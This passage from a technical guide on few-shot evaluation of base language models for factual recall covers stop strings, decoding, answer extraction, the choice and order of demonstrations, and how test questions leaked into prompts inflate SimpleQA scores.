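Without a working stop string, the model goes on to invent further questions and answer them, as in the example above. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, print a real case from a model with 360 million parameters that can look up facts in an external store. Asked who wrote *Rage*, it named Bob Woodward, began a new line, asked itself for the main idea of the book, and started to answer. (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* turns stopping off on purpose, to see whether models write out memorised test questions.)

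The effect of the run-on text on the score depends on the grading method. Under exact match, the output never equals the reference answer, so the score drops to almost zero, which is easy to notice. A model grader receives several answers and may mark a correct one wrong because of later text. A script that searches the output for the reference answer can make the opposite error and give credit for a name that appears in an invented question.

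A line break can also stop the model too early. If the output starts with one, the result is an empty string. Many empty answers therefore suggest a problem with the prompt's layout, not missing knowledge.

The token limit ends outputs that never reach the stop string. Feldman and colleagues allow 32 tokens, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* allows 256 on TriviaQA. When the stop string works, a generous limit adds little computation, since most answers end after a few tokens. A tight limit cuts off long names and titles, and the grader then marks the incomplete answers wrong. The evaluator can check for this by counting the outputs that ended at the limit; a test with one-line answers should have almost none.

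### Greedy decoding or sampling

In greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable next token, so repeated runs should give the same answer. *LLaMA*, Feldman and colleagues, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* all use greedy decoding for their recall tests. In sampling, the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

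Greedy decoding and sampling measure different things. Suppose each possible answer is a single token, and the model gives the right one a probability of 40% and three wrong ones 20% each. Greedy decoding gets this question right every time, and a single sample gets it right in 40% of runs. If the right answer has 20% and a wrong one has 40%, greedy decoding always gets it wrong, and a single sample still gets it right in 20% of runs. Leaving a tool's default temperature in place is a common mistake. The score then changes from run to run and is usually lower, because a model's first choice is right more often than its others.

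Sampling becomes useful when the evaluator draws many answers and keeps the most frequent. Khalil and Mourad drew 64 to 256 per question at a temperature of 0.7 and cut each one at the first line break. For numbers, they grouped answers within 5% of each other and took the median of the largest group. Varying the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 made no difference beyond noise once they readjusted the share of samples an answer needed. Only very low temperatures did harm, because the samples were nearly identical. A score from voting isn't comparable with one from a single greedy answer, even if the prompts are the same.

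### Extracting the answer

Cutting the output at the line break is sometimes not enough, because base models tend to add details after an answer ("Michio Sugeno, a Japanese engineer"). *LLaMA* therefore also cuts at a comma or a final full stop, and *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) cuts at the first comma or full stop. Both then normalise the answer and compare it with the answer key.

These rules were written for TriviaQA and similar sets. On SimpleQA, they would destroy many correct answers:

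| Model's answer | Cut at the line break | Cut at the first comma or full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Sugeno, a Japanese engineer | Michio Sugeno, a Japanese engineer | Michio Sugeno |
| June 24, 1896 | June 24, 1896 | June 24 |
| 2,111,578 | 2,111,578 | 2 |
| J. R. R. Tolkien | J. R. R. Tolkien | J |

Almost a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, so an evaluator who reuses a TriviaQA script that cuts the output at the first comma can remove the year from many answers and lose a large part of the score. With a model grader, it is safer to cut only at the line break, since the grader can ignore harmless extra details.

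For TriviaQA, Feldman and colleagues count an answer as correct if any accepted string appears in the first 100 characters of the output. They call this exact match too, but it is more lenient than comparing whole strings. A model that listed three candidates would pass if one of them was right.

### Unfinished statements

The prompt can also end in a statement for the model to complete. Khalil and Mourad wrote one template for each kind of fact in the 2026 LM-KBC challenge, a competition in extracting facts from language models. X stands for the subject, and the last column gives the number of demonstrations.

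| Fact | Template, up to the answer | k |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The total area of X is | 5 |
| Capacity of a venue | The seating capacity of X is | 5 |
| Neighbouring countries | Countries sharing a land border with X: | 12 |
| Stock exchange | X stock exchange listings: | 12 |
| Place of death | City where X died (or none if alive as of 1 July 2026): | 12 |
| Award winners | Recipients of X: | 4 |

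A statement can tightly constrain the form of the answer, including its unit. In the area template, every demonstration continues with a number followed by "square kilometres". Where a fact might not exist, such as the place of death of a living person, about a third of the demonstrations have the answer "none". This gives a base model a way to decline, which ordinary question-and-answer demonstrations do not.

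Khalil and Mourad advise never asking a base model a question, but they make one exception when checking doubtful award winners. They show the base model ten yes-or-no questions with their answers, such as whether Barack Obama got the Nobel Peace Prize, and then ask about the candidate in the same way. They did not compare statements with answered questions for recalling facts from a base model, so few-shot questions might have worked as well as statements for that task.

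Statements also have drawbacks. Someone has to write a template for every kind of fact, which is practical for six relations but not for SimpleQA, where the questions are too varied. The wording can also give away part of the answer. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work on the positions people have held, in which "X is elected Y" scored better than "X has the position of Y". The word "elected" rules out answers such as "professor" and favours answers such as "president".

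In Chinese, an unfinished statement is also more likely to end inside a token. Xu and colleagues found that the words for "is a" (是一个) form a single token for Qwen3, so ending a prompt with "is" (是) makes the natural continuation improbable. They tested two remedies on Qwen3-32B. Token healing removes the prompt's last token and requires the model's new text to begin with the removed characters. It brought accuracy to 99% in Chinese but only 83% in German. ByteSampler, which accounts for every way of dividing the end of the prompt into tokens, reached 100% in both.

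### Lists of facts without a question

Wu and colleagues went further and removed the wording altogether. To test whether a model knows when Einstein was born, they list other people with their birth years and end with Einstein's name:

```
Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein
```

In general, with subjects x₁ to xₙ, their answers y₁ to yₙ and the target subject x, the prompt is

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x

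A bare list of names and years doesn't state the relation, so the model has to infer from the pairs that the years are birth years. The examples therefore have to convey the question as well as show the form of the answer. Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Llama 2 7B and the physicist Peter Grünberg, born in 1939. When "was born in" stood between each name and year, two examples were enough for the model to answer 1939, even when the years in them were wrong. With a bare list, the model answered 2007 after one example and 1939 after four, but it answered 2007 again when some of the four years were wrong.

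This is a single case, but larger tests gave similar results. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a list of 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years and measured the probability of each correct year given the list up to that point. This probability rose along the list and levelled off at about 0.85. Replacing 40 of the pairs with invented people hardly affected the other entries, but giving 40 real laureates wrong years considerably lowered the probabilities for nearby entries.

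Wu and colleagues mostly score a fact by comparing the right answer with 99 plausible wrong ones. They multiply the probabilities of each candidate's tokens and count the fact as known if the right answer has the highest result. This method needs no stop string or answer extraction, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and a list of wrong answers for every fact. It is also an easier test, because the model doesn't have to produce the answer unaided.

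Across 12 relations and four open models, lists of 50 examples scored 0.61 and hand-written templates 0.45 when the models had to write the answer. When the models chose among 100 answers, so that the form of the answer no longer mattered, the scores were 0.78 and 0.71, a gap less than half as large. For one relation, Wu and colleagues also tested lists with template wording between the pairs, keeping the number of examples the same. The bare list did about as well as the list with wording, or better for some models. The list's advantage over a template therefore probably comes mostly from the examples, not from leaving out the words.

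The method suits databases with hundreds of facts of the same kind. SimpleQA has few such groups, apart from clusters like the Colombian municipalities, so its questions have to stay in the prompt.

### How many demonstrations

If demonstrations only settle the form of the answer, their benefit ought to level off once nearly all answers have that form. The results in *LLaMA*, which are percentages correct under exact match, fit this on TriviaQA but less well on Natural Questions:

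| Question set | Model | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-7B | 50.0 | 53.4 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-65B | 68.2 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA-7B | 16.8 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA-65B | 23.8 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 39.9 |

On TriviaQA, five demonstrations gave the larger model 4.4 of the 4.8 points it gained from 64. On Natural Questions, they gave it 11.2 of 16.1, and the score was still rising. A handful of examples is enough to show that an answer is a few words long. Finer conventions, such as how much of a name or date the answer key contains, probably take more examples to show, and they matter most when the key accepts few variants.

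*The Structural Attention Tax* (2026) varied k from 1 to 7 on TriviaQA and found almost no change. LLaMA-3-8B stayed between 70% and 72%, and Mistral-7B fell from 72.5% to 70%. However, the prompts also contained retrieved facts, so the experiment did not test recall alone.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports much larger swings for five models accessed through online services. Llama 3.3 70B had its best F1 score, 0.91, with no examples and fell to 0.64 with two, while GPT-4o-mini did best with eight. The results are mainly a warning against assuming that more examples always help, because the paper did not test recall in base models.

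Developers mostly use 5 demonstrations when they report results on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, though *DeepSeek-V4* uses 25. Prompt length is no longer a reason to use only a few demonstrations. According to EvalScope, a SimpleQA question with its short instruction averages 118 characters, so a demonstration takes roughly 30 tokens, 5 take about 150, and 25 take about 750. Sixty-four would take around 1,900 tokens, which is nearly all of GPT-3's 2,048-token context window but only a small fraction of a current model's.

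For TriviaQA, *DeepSeek-V4* uses only 5 demonstrations. The answer keys may be the reason. SimpleQA Verified has a single reference answer per question, so exact match is stricter than on TriviaQA, and the demonstrations need to show the format the key uses for each type of answer. If an evaluator draws five demonstrations at random from questions with SimpleQA's mix of answers, the chance that none has a date as its answer is 0.672⁵, or 14%. For a type that makes up a tenth of the answers, it is 59%. With 25 demonstrations, the chance of having no date is negligible, and the chance of missing the rarer type is 7%.

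With a model grader, the exact form of the answers matters less, and five demonstrations may be enough. A simple check is to run the same questions with 5 and with 25 demonstrations. If the score rises by more than chance would explain, either five were too few to establish the form of the answers, or some of the additional twenty revealed answers to test questions.

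## How the choice of examples changes the score

Two prompts with the same layout and number of demonstrations can still give different scores. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) put four solved facts before each blank in LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test, and repeated this with five random sets of four. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 62.0% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A smaller 2.7-billion-parameter version averaged 35.8% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

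No published experiment seems to have varied the demonstrations for a base model on SimpleQA or SimpleQA Verified. The evidence comes from LAMA, older question sets, and tasks that have little to do with recall, such as sentiment classification. Some of this evidence applies to SimpleQA much better than the rest.

### The kind of answer the examples call for

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from showing what type of answer is expected. Before each LAMA blank, they gave BERT-large ten random facts with their answers filled in, leaving out any that shared the target's answer. Its accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. About 11.8% of the answers changed from wrong to right, and 5.9% from right to wrong.

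They then gave each relation a type, such as "city", which was the narrowest Wikidata category that covers more than 80% of the relation's answers. This let them test whether the demonstrations helped BERT predict the right city or only helped it predict a city. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up the ranking in 33.1% of cases, moved down in 31.5% and did not move in the rest. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank) barely changed, from 0.491 to 0.494.

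The relation "country of citizenship" is an extreme case. BERT scored zero with the hand-written template, "x is y citizen", and 43% with demonstrations. Every corrected answer had previously been of the wrong type.

This is close to ideal behaviour for a recall test. However, Cao and colleagues tested only models that fill in blanks, and they warn that GPT-style models may work differently.

SimpleQA's questions usually state the answer type ("which city", "what year"), so the model learns less about type from the demonstrations and more about how to write the answer. Models imitate such conventions closely, including unintended ones. In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) used questions with several right answers. When they sorted the answers in the demonstrations alphabetically, Llama 2 13B listed its own answers alphabetically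 94% of the time, against about 55% when the demonstration answers were in random order. The model also listed 1.5 more answers on average.

The examples should make the convention as clear as possible. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares two pools of ten examples, one that fits several rules and one that fits only one. Examples from the second pool led to more exact matches, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. For SimpleQA, if a demonstration pairs a "when" question with the answer "1937", it is unclear whether the next answer should be a year or a full date. Specifying the day, month and year in the demonstration's question removes this ambiguity.

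When the answers are numbers, their size is a further problem. Khalil and Mourad sorted the areas in their training data, divided them into five equal groups and took one demonstration from each. Their prompt therefore has Lake Victoria, at 68,800 square kilometres, next to Lake Constance, at 536. They wanted to avoid pulling the model's estimates towards one part of the range, as five small lakes might. Their reasoning is plausible, but they did not test the rule separately from the rest of their system. The rule also suits a list of areas better than SimpleQA, where one number may be a count of visitors and the next a count of television episodes.

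### Facts the model already knows

Demonstrations can contain facts the model has learned or facts it hasn't. If it has learned none of them, the prompt may lead it to produce any plausible name. If it has learned all of them, it may guess less often when it is uncertain. Lee and colleagues tested both ideas.

The researchers first had each model answer the training questions, then built sets of five demonstrations. For each question in an "unknown" set, the model had found none of the right answers. It had found about half of them for each question in a "half-known" set, and all of them for each question in a "known" set. The questions' similarity to the rest of the training set was kept roughly equal across the sets so that it would not confound the comparison. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers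 that it found.

| Question set | Model | Random | Unknown | Half-known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Llama 2 13B | 18.0 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| QAMPARI | Llama 2 13B | 10.3 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-3.5 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| QUEST | Llama 2 13B | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| QUEST | GPT-3.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

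The half-known set scored highest in every row, but never by more than 1.6 points over random demonstrations. Unknown examples did better than random ones in three of the six rows and better than known ones in two, so these results don't fully support the claim in the paper's summary that unknown examples lower performance.

A separate experiment gives clearer support for using facts the model already knows as examples. Lee and colleagues kept the demonstration questions the same and showed only one of the right answers to each, chosen by the probability the model assigned to it. On all three question sets, the model's own answers tended to be more accurate when the answers in the prompt were more probable.

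A SimpleQA question has one answer, so no single demonstration can be half-known. The nearest equivalent is to mix questions the model can answer with ones it can't. Lee and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems. Llama 2 scored 36.4% when the prompt contained three problems it could solve and three it couldn't, compared with 32.0% for six it could solve and 33.1% for six it couldn't. It is unknown whether mixing also raises scores on single-answer recall.

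Tailoring the mixture of known and unknown facts to each model in a comparison would be a mistake, because the models would then get different prompts. With a shared set, a small model may recall only half the facts while a large model recalls all of them. Including some well-known facts and some obscure ones is a reasonable compromise, and the differences in score are too small to justify much more effort.

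### Repeated answers and the order of the examples

Language models tend to reuse answers that they have just seen. With four demonstrations on LAMA, Zhao and colleagues found that 50.2% of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four in the prompt. Repeating one of them would have been correct in only 24.7% of cases. The later a demonstration came, the more the model overused its answer:

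| Position of the demonstration | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess use of its answer (percentage points) | 8.5 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 16.1 |

A repeated answer is often right on LAMA because many of its facts share an answer. Cao and colleagues calculated that a relation's five most common answers cover 48% of its facts on average. They built a second set of facts in which each answer to a relation occurred equally often. Without demonstrations, BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the second set, although its answers were distributed in much the same way. Much of its apparent recall on LAMA therefore came from guessing common answers, and demonstrations that contain such answers could encourage the same guesses.

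SimpleQA's answers are far more varied, so a model that copies one from the prompt will almost always be wrong. But if a demonstration happens to share its answer with a test question, copying earns a point without any recall. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of reading physics spectra, reports that in early trials models sometimes repeated the examples' answers instead of working out their own. Its example answers therefore do not overlap with its test answers, so copying cannot raise the score.

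Zhao and colleagues also devised a correction for a model's preference for certain answers. They replaced the subject of the target with a meaningless string, as in "N/A was born in", and recorded how probable each answer was then. An answer's corrected score is

P(answer | demonstrations, real target) / P(answer | demonstrations, meaningless target)

Without demonstrations, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's LAMA score from 23.5% to 30.1%. With one, four or eight demonstrations, it changed the score by at most 0.2 points. The preference for particular answers may therefore lower a large model's score only slightly once the prompt includes a few examples, or the meaningless target may not capture the whole preference.

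The order of the demonstrations is known for having large effects, mainly because of results on classification tasks. Zhao and colleagues raised the smaller GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4% just by rearranging four examples. Because the only possible answers are positive and negative, a slight bias towards the last answer in the prompt can decide a large share of the cases. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found such effects at every model size they tried, and an order that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another.

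The effects look smaller in more recent work. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, nearly all with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters, on classification, multiple-choice and mathematics tasks. They used ten sets of demonstrations per task and tried each set in ten orders. Scores had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 across sets. On tasks that required a free-form answer, the choice of examples mattered about 46% more than their order. Small tuned models can still be sensitive to a single label. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave models one demonstration and tested whether they could tell if one sentence follows from another. The demonstration's label significantly affected the results of most of the five models.

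The little direct evidence available suggests that the order of the demonstrations has only a small effect on factual questions. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried five orders of the same demonstrations on Natural Questions, and the scores ranged only from 41.6% to 42.8%. Putting the examples most similar to the target last worked best on Natural Questions but slightly worse on TriviaQA and WebQuestions. A recall test can therefore use any order, as long as it is the same for every model and the evaluator didn't choose it by its score.

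### Examples that resemble the target question

Liu and colleagues' score of 41.6% on Natural Questions is much higher than the 29.9% that Brown and colleagues reported for GPT-3, although both used the same model and the same number of demonstrations. Liu and colleagues scored higher because they chose new demonstrations for every target question. They used an embedding model to find the 64 training questions most similar to the target (10 for TriviaQA, because 64 would not fit) and put these in the prompt with their answers.

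For a product that has to answer questions, this is a sensible method. In a recall test, it can put the answer in the prompt. Liu and colleagues print three cases in which similar demonstrations corrected GPT-3's answer:

| Target question, in short | One of the similar demonstrations | With random demonstrations | With similar demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which garden was the model for the Mughal Gardens in New Delhi? | The same question in other words, answered with "The Persian style of architecture" | Shalimar gardens | The Persian gardens |
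| Which city had Zeus as its patron god? | A question about the statue of Zeus at Olympia | Athens | Olympia |
| Where did the Dewey decimal system come from? | Where the name Jack Russell came from, answered with "Reverend John Russell" | The Library of Congress | Melvil Dewey |

In the first case, the demonstration contains the answer, and in the Zeus case, the wording of a demonstration's question does. Only the Dewey example does what a demonstration should, by showing that the answer to a "where from" question can be a person.

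A prompt can also help without containing the answer. Cao and colleagues placed a passage from a search system before each LAMA blank. Passages that contained the answer raised BERT-large's score on those blanks from 34.8% to 64.1%, while passages without the answer slightly lowered the score on theirs. When the researchers masked the answer in the passages, the overall score was still 35.7%, compared with 30.4% with no passage. The gain came mainly from blanks where BERT could reconstruct the masked answer from the rest of the passage.

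#### Repeated questions in the training and test portions

Demonstrations similar to a test question can easily reveal its answer because the older question sets contain many paraphrased questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, took 1,000 test questions from each of three sets. For each question, annotators checked up to 50 training questions with a similar answer and marked any paraphrases. The sets contain no exact duplicates, but 28% to 34% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training portion. One pair is "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

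The developers of these sets had split them at random, so paraphrases of the same question could end up in both the training and test portions. Lewis and colleagues tested how much this helps a method that has no knowledge and simply returns the answer to the most similar training question. On Natural Questions, this method scored 26.7%, slightly more than BART, a language model that they had trained on the same questions. It scored 69.4% on the test questions that had a paraphrase in the training portion.

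These figures make it possible to estimate how much of Liu and colleagues' gain could come from copying. Suppose that GPT-3 does equally well on repeated and new questions when its demonstrations are random, and that similar demonstrations raise it to the copying method's score on the repeated ones and change nothing else. Then

gain from copying = share of repeated questions × (copying score on them − score with random demonstrations)

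For Natural Questions, this is 0.325 × (69.4 − 28.6), or 13.3 points.

| | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with random demonstrations (%) | 28.6 | 41.0 | 59.2 |
| Score with similar demonstrations (%) | 41.6 | 50.2 | 62.4 |
| Actual gain (points) | 13.0 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| Test questions with a paraphrase in training (%) | 32.5 | 27.5 | 33.6 |
| Copying score on those questions (%) | 69.4 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
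| Estimated gain from copying (points) | 13.3 | 10.4 | 7.5 |

Copying alone could account for the whole gain on Natural Questions and WebQuestions. The estimated gain from copying is probably too high, since repeated questions tend to be about well-known things, which GPT-3 would often get right anyway. That would also explain why the actual gain on TriviaQA is so much smaller than the estimate. The TriviaQA column is the least reliable, because Liu and colleagues scored GPT-3 on the development questions, while the overlap figures are for the test questions. They do not give separate scores for repeated and new questions, which would be needed to tell how much of the gain comes from copying. They found that the gain grew with the number of training questions to search, but this could be because there were more answers to copy or because the examples better showed the form of the answer.

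Choosing demonstrations at random avoids nearly all of this overlap. In Natural Questions, a test question that is repeated in the training set has on average 2.8 paraphrases among the 79,168 training questions, so the chance that 64 random demonstrations include one is about 0.2%. Only two or three of the 3,610 test questions would have a paraphrase in their prompt.

The overlap also changes how to read GPT-3's early results on Natural Questions, where T5-11B+SSM beat it after training on the training questions. Lewis and colleagues found that T5-11B+SSM got 77.2% of the repeated questions right but only 9.4% of those whose answers did not occur in training. About two thirds of its correct answers were to repeated questions. GPT-3 had seen only a few random training questions in its prompt, so T5's higher score was weaker evidence of greater knowledge than it appeared.

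SimpleQA has no training set, so anyone who wanted demonstrations similar to the target question would have to search the test questions, which is worse than searching a separate training set. In a recall test, the demonstrations should resemble the target question only in form.

### Wrong answers and unhelpful right ones

If demonstrations mainly show the form of an answer, it might not matter whether their answers are right. This is roughly true in classification, where *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that giving the examples random labels did little harm. A film review with the wrong label still shows what a review looks like and that the answer must be "positive" or "negative".

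Open questions don't have a short list of labels that the prompt can reveal in this way. A wrong name still shows that the answer should be a name, so some of the benefit should remain. But a series of false answers also makes it more likely that the text is a collection of students' mistakes or a joke quiz, where the most likely next answer is wrong too. In Wu and colleagues' lists of Nobel laureates, wrong birth years lowered the probability of the right years nearby, which is some evidence for this effect. The more of the facts a model has learned, the more easily it can detect that the answers are false. Correct answers avoid this risk and are no harder to include in a prompt, so the evaluator should check every demonstration against a source.

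Examples can lower a model's score even when they are labelled correctly. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave tuned models 32 labelled film reviews, then replaced some or all of them with edited versions that were also labelled correctly. An edit might change "I can say" to "I can't say" before a word of praise, and the label from positive to negative. When they replaced all 32, Llama 2 7B's score on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The scores of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models hardly changed.

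Replacing the reviews with irrelevant facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, lowered scores only mildly, so the models were evidently still performing the task. Qiu and colleagues argue that the edited reviews taught a misleading rule, that positive-sounding wording signals a negative label. Position also affected Llama 2 7B's score. With 28 reviews replaced, it scored 58.1% when the four ordinary reviews came first and 72.9% when they were placed at random.

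Scores fell less on logic problems, where the researchers added distracting facts to the examples. On the hardest problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.8% with ordinary examples, 51.9% with the distracting facts added and 53.0% with no examples.

None of these tasks tests recall, and the models were tuned. A comparable mistake in a recall test would be to fill the prompt with trick questions, where the obvious answer is wrong. A small base model might then learn to avoid the answer it would otherwise give. This is speculative, but using plain questions is an easy way to avoid the risk.

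### Examples that decline to answer

Demonstrations that answer "I don't know" should make a model decline more often. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) comes closest to testing this directly. Its prompts for factual questions include examples whose answer is "UNANSWERED". Models refused more often when the prompts had a larger share of these examples and a more strongly worded instruction. Because both changed at once, the effect of the examples alone is unclear.

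Khalil and Mourad had good reason to include empty answers, since nearly a fifth of the questions in their competition had no answer, and leaving one of these blank earned full marks while a guess earned nothing. For relations where the answer could be missing, 18% to 42% of the training cases were empty, so making a third of the demonstrations empty roughly matched the data. With these examples and a rule that discarded answers too few samples agreed on, the system reached an F1 score of 0.773 for deciding when to leave a question blank. A separate check on whether a person was still alive raised the score to 0.798. Even then, 28% of the questions the system left blank did have an answer.

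SimpleQA is different because every question has an answer. Suppose the earlier hypothetical base model, which got 300 of 1,000 questions right, declines 300 questions when the prompt includes "I don't know", and that it would have got 30 of those right.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 300 | 700 | 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
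| With "I don't know" | 270 | 430 | 300 | 27.0% | 38.6% | 31.8% |

When some of the demonstrations have "I don't know" as their answer, accuracy falls and F1 rises, although the model's weights are the same. The size of the shift would probably depend on where "I don't know" appears in the prompt and how often, since models overuse answers that are repeated or come late. It would also differ between models, which makes their scores harder to compare. Such demonstrations belong in a test of whether a model can tell what it knows, but in a recall test they only hide some of the facts the model could have produced.

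### Five demonstrations for SimpleQA Verified

The following five are original, in the style of SimpleQA, and appear in the order in which they would stand in the prompt.

| Question | Answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the architect of the Einstein Tower in Potsdam? | Erich Mendelsohn | person |
| On what day, month, and year did the airship Hindenburg catch fire at Lakehurst? | May 6, 1937 | date |
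| In which Austrian town was the composer Anton Bruckner born? | Ansfelden | place |
| How many sonnets did the 1609 quarto of Shakespeare's sonnets contain? | 154 | number |
| Which ship did Ernest Shackleton's crew abandon in the Weddell Sea in 1915? | Endurance | other name |

Each example has a different type of answer. Dates and people matter most because they make up more than half of SimpleQA's answers, so the date follows the format in SimpleQA's key and the architect's name appears in full. The number has no unit or acceptable range. The key for SimpleQA Verified includes such ranges in brackets, but a base model that saw one in an example would probably start inventing its own.

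The facts about the Hindenburg, the sonnets and the Endurance are familiar enough that most large base models should recall them. Those about Ansfelden and Mendelsohn are harder, at least for small models. This mix of easier and harder examples follows the one that worked best for Lee and colleagues, but it isn't adapted to any one model.

The example answers are also unlikely to be correct for other questions. This is why the number is 154 rather than a number like 12, which could easily be the right answer to a test question about a small count. "Endurance" comes last because models copy the last answer most. If a model gives it as the answer to a question about a politician, the evaluator will see immediately that the model copied it.

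The five example questions cover different subjects, and none is a trick question or has "I don't know" as its answer. The same five come before every test question for every model. The evaluator still has to compare them with all 1,000 test questions, because a test question about Bruckner's life or Shackleton's voyage would be reason enough to replace the example on that subject. Any replacement should be made before the first run, since trying several sets and keeping the one with the best score would bias the result.

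Five examples can't show every convention in the answer key. These five include no month with a year, no large number with commas and no title of a book or film. An evaluator who uses exact match and has room for 25 demonstrations can add examples of each. If the 25 followed SimpleQA's mix of answer types, about eight answers would be dates and six would be people.

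## How examples taken from the test set inflate the score

Because SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified have no separate demonstration pool, evaluators may borrow some of the test questions, as Brown and colleagues did with the Winograd puzzles. The trouble starts if the borrowed questions also count towards the score, because each of them then comes up as a target question with its own answer higher in the prompt:

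```
Question: Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?
Answer: Michio Sugeno

Question: Who was the architect of the Einstein Tower in Potsdam?
Answer: Erich Mendelsohn

Question: Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?
Answer:
```

A model can answer this question correctly without ever having come across Sugeno by copying the answer from the demonstration, since text that repeats a question usually repeats the answer too. The copied answer is identical to the one in the answer key, so it passes exact match. It passes even when the key is wrong or contains something no model would write unprompted, such as the bracketed acceptable ranges in SimpleQA Verified.

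### How much the copied answers add

Let N be the number of scored questions and k the number of demonstrations among them, with the same demonstrations in every prompt. The model gets a share p of the other N − k questions right from memory. It gets a share c of the k demonstrations right, mostly by copying. The reported score s is the number of right answers divided by N:

s = [(N − k)p + kc] / N = p + (k/N)(c − p)

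The last term is the inflation. A capable model should copy almost perfectly, so the four cases below assume c = 1.

| Test | N | k | p | Reported score | Inflation in points | Inflation relative to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 5 | 35.3% | 35.37% | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 25 | 30.0% | 31.75% | 1.75 | 5.8% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 5 | 3.4% | 3.88% | 0.48 | 14% |
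| A 100-question subset | 100 | 5 | 30.0% | 33.50% | 3.50 | 12% |

The cases are hypothetical, but their numbers are realistic. *Step 3.5 Flash* lists a 5-shot score of 35.3 for Kimi K2 on SimpleQA, and *DeepSeek-V4* lists 30.1 for V4-Flash on SimpleQA Verified with 25 demonstrations. Vollmer measured 3.4% for a ten-billion-parameter model with five demonstrations. There is no evidence that any of these evaluators included their demonstrations in the questions they scored.

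On the full SimpleQA, the error is about as small as the rounding in a results table. It matters more for a weak model. In the third case, the model recalls about 34 answers and copies five, which raises its score by about a seventh. The error also matters on a small subset, which a developer might use for quick checks during training.

Each additional leaked demonstration adds (c − p)/N to the score. With 1,000 questions and p = 30%, that is 0.07 points, so going from 5 demonstrations to 25 raises the score by 1.4 points even if the model gains nothing from seeing more examples. In an experiment that varies the number of demonstrations, this alone would make the score rise steadily. Averaging over repeated tests doesn't remove the inflation, because it always has the same sign.

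### Comparing models and recovering the clean score

If two models, A and B, get the same prompts and both copy perfectly, the gap between their reported scores is

s_A − s_B = (1 − k/N)(p_A − p_B)

If two models copy leaked answers equally reliably, leaking 25 of 1,000 test questions into the demonstrations shrinks a true gap of 25 points to 24.4. The weaker model gains slightly more because it had more questions left to get right, but the ranking can't change. If the models copy at different rates, c_A and c_B, the gap also changes by (k/N)(c_A − c_B), where k is the number of leaked questions and N is the total number of test questions. For copying rates of 100% and 80%, this is half a point.

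Comparisons between different set-ups are less safe. Suppose two models would both score 30% on a clean test, but the first model's score includes 25 demonstration questions and the second's excludes them. The first model then leads by 1.75 points. V4-Flash leads the older V3.2 by 1.8 points on SimpleQA Verified, so a leak of this size could create or hide a difference that developers would report as progress. DeepSeek tested those two models under the same settings, which protects that comparison.

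Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (Ns − kc) / (N − k)

For the second case in the table, this is (317.5 − 25) / 975, or 30%. When c is unknown, setting it to 1 gives a lower bound on p, and s is an upper bound as long as copying works at least as well as recall. An evaluator who has the results for each question can skip the formula and average over the N − k clean questions.

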